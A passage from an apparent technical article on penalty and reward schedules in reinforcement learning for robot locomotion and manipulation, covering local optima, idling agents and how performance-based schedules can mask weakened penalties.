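Without penalties, bounding scores highest, so the robot may well learn it. With penalties at full weight, trotting is by far the best choice, but to switch, the robot would have to pass through a clumsy mixture of the two gaits. If bounding less and less vigorously reduces its losses, the robot may slow to a halt instead, in which case the schedule has led it into a local optimum.

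With a starting factor of 0.3, trotting already scores higher than bounding while the robot is learning which gait to use. This favors starting with weak penalties, as Hwangbo and colleagues did, over starting with none. The argument isn't decisive, because robots trained with the Solo12 ramp, which starts from zero, still learned to satisfy the penalties while following their commands. A slow ramp may also help, because the robot can adjust its gait while the penalties are still moderate.

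*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) reports a related difficulty with task rewards. Its robots had to reach a series of positions in four stages. One comparison method minimized the reward for completed stages to encourage the policy to move on to later ones. The policy kept collecting rewards from the stages it had already mastered, because moving to a new stage brought no reward at first.

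### Schedules that end in idling

If the final reward is higher for idling than for moving, no schedule can keep an agent moving once training goes on long enough. The pedestrians that ended up standing still had first learned to walk. Knox and colleagues' rising collision weight also can't keep an agent moving under such a reward.

Freitag and colleagues' robot arm tasks may include another example. With a final weight of 0.25 on the behaviour reward, agents that learned the task first kept a success rate of about 100%. Their success fell at higher weights. At 0.75, where the behaviour reward counts three times as much as the task reward, it was close to zero with or without the schedule. The first phase was the same for every final weight, so the agents had presumably learned the tasks by the end of it. They must then have lost the skill when the behaviour reward came in, either because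 the final reward favours giving up the task or because training became unstable.

A schedule tied to performance can hide this problem. If strong penalties make the robot fail, the schedule lowers the penalty factor and the robot keeps working, but under a weaker penalty than the designer specified. Automatic multipliers respond to cost instead, so they can keep raising the penalty after the agent has started to fail. With a performance-based schedule, the designer should record the factor's final value. A robot that walks well at a factor of 0.6 might stand still at 1, so its walking doesn't show that the full penalty weights are sound.
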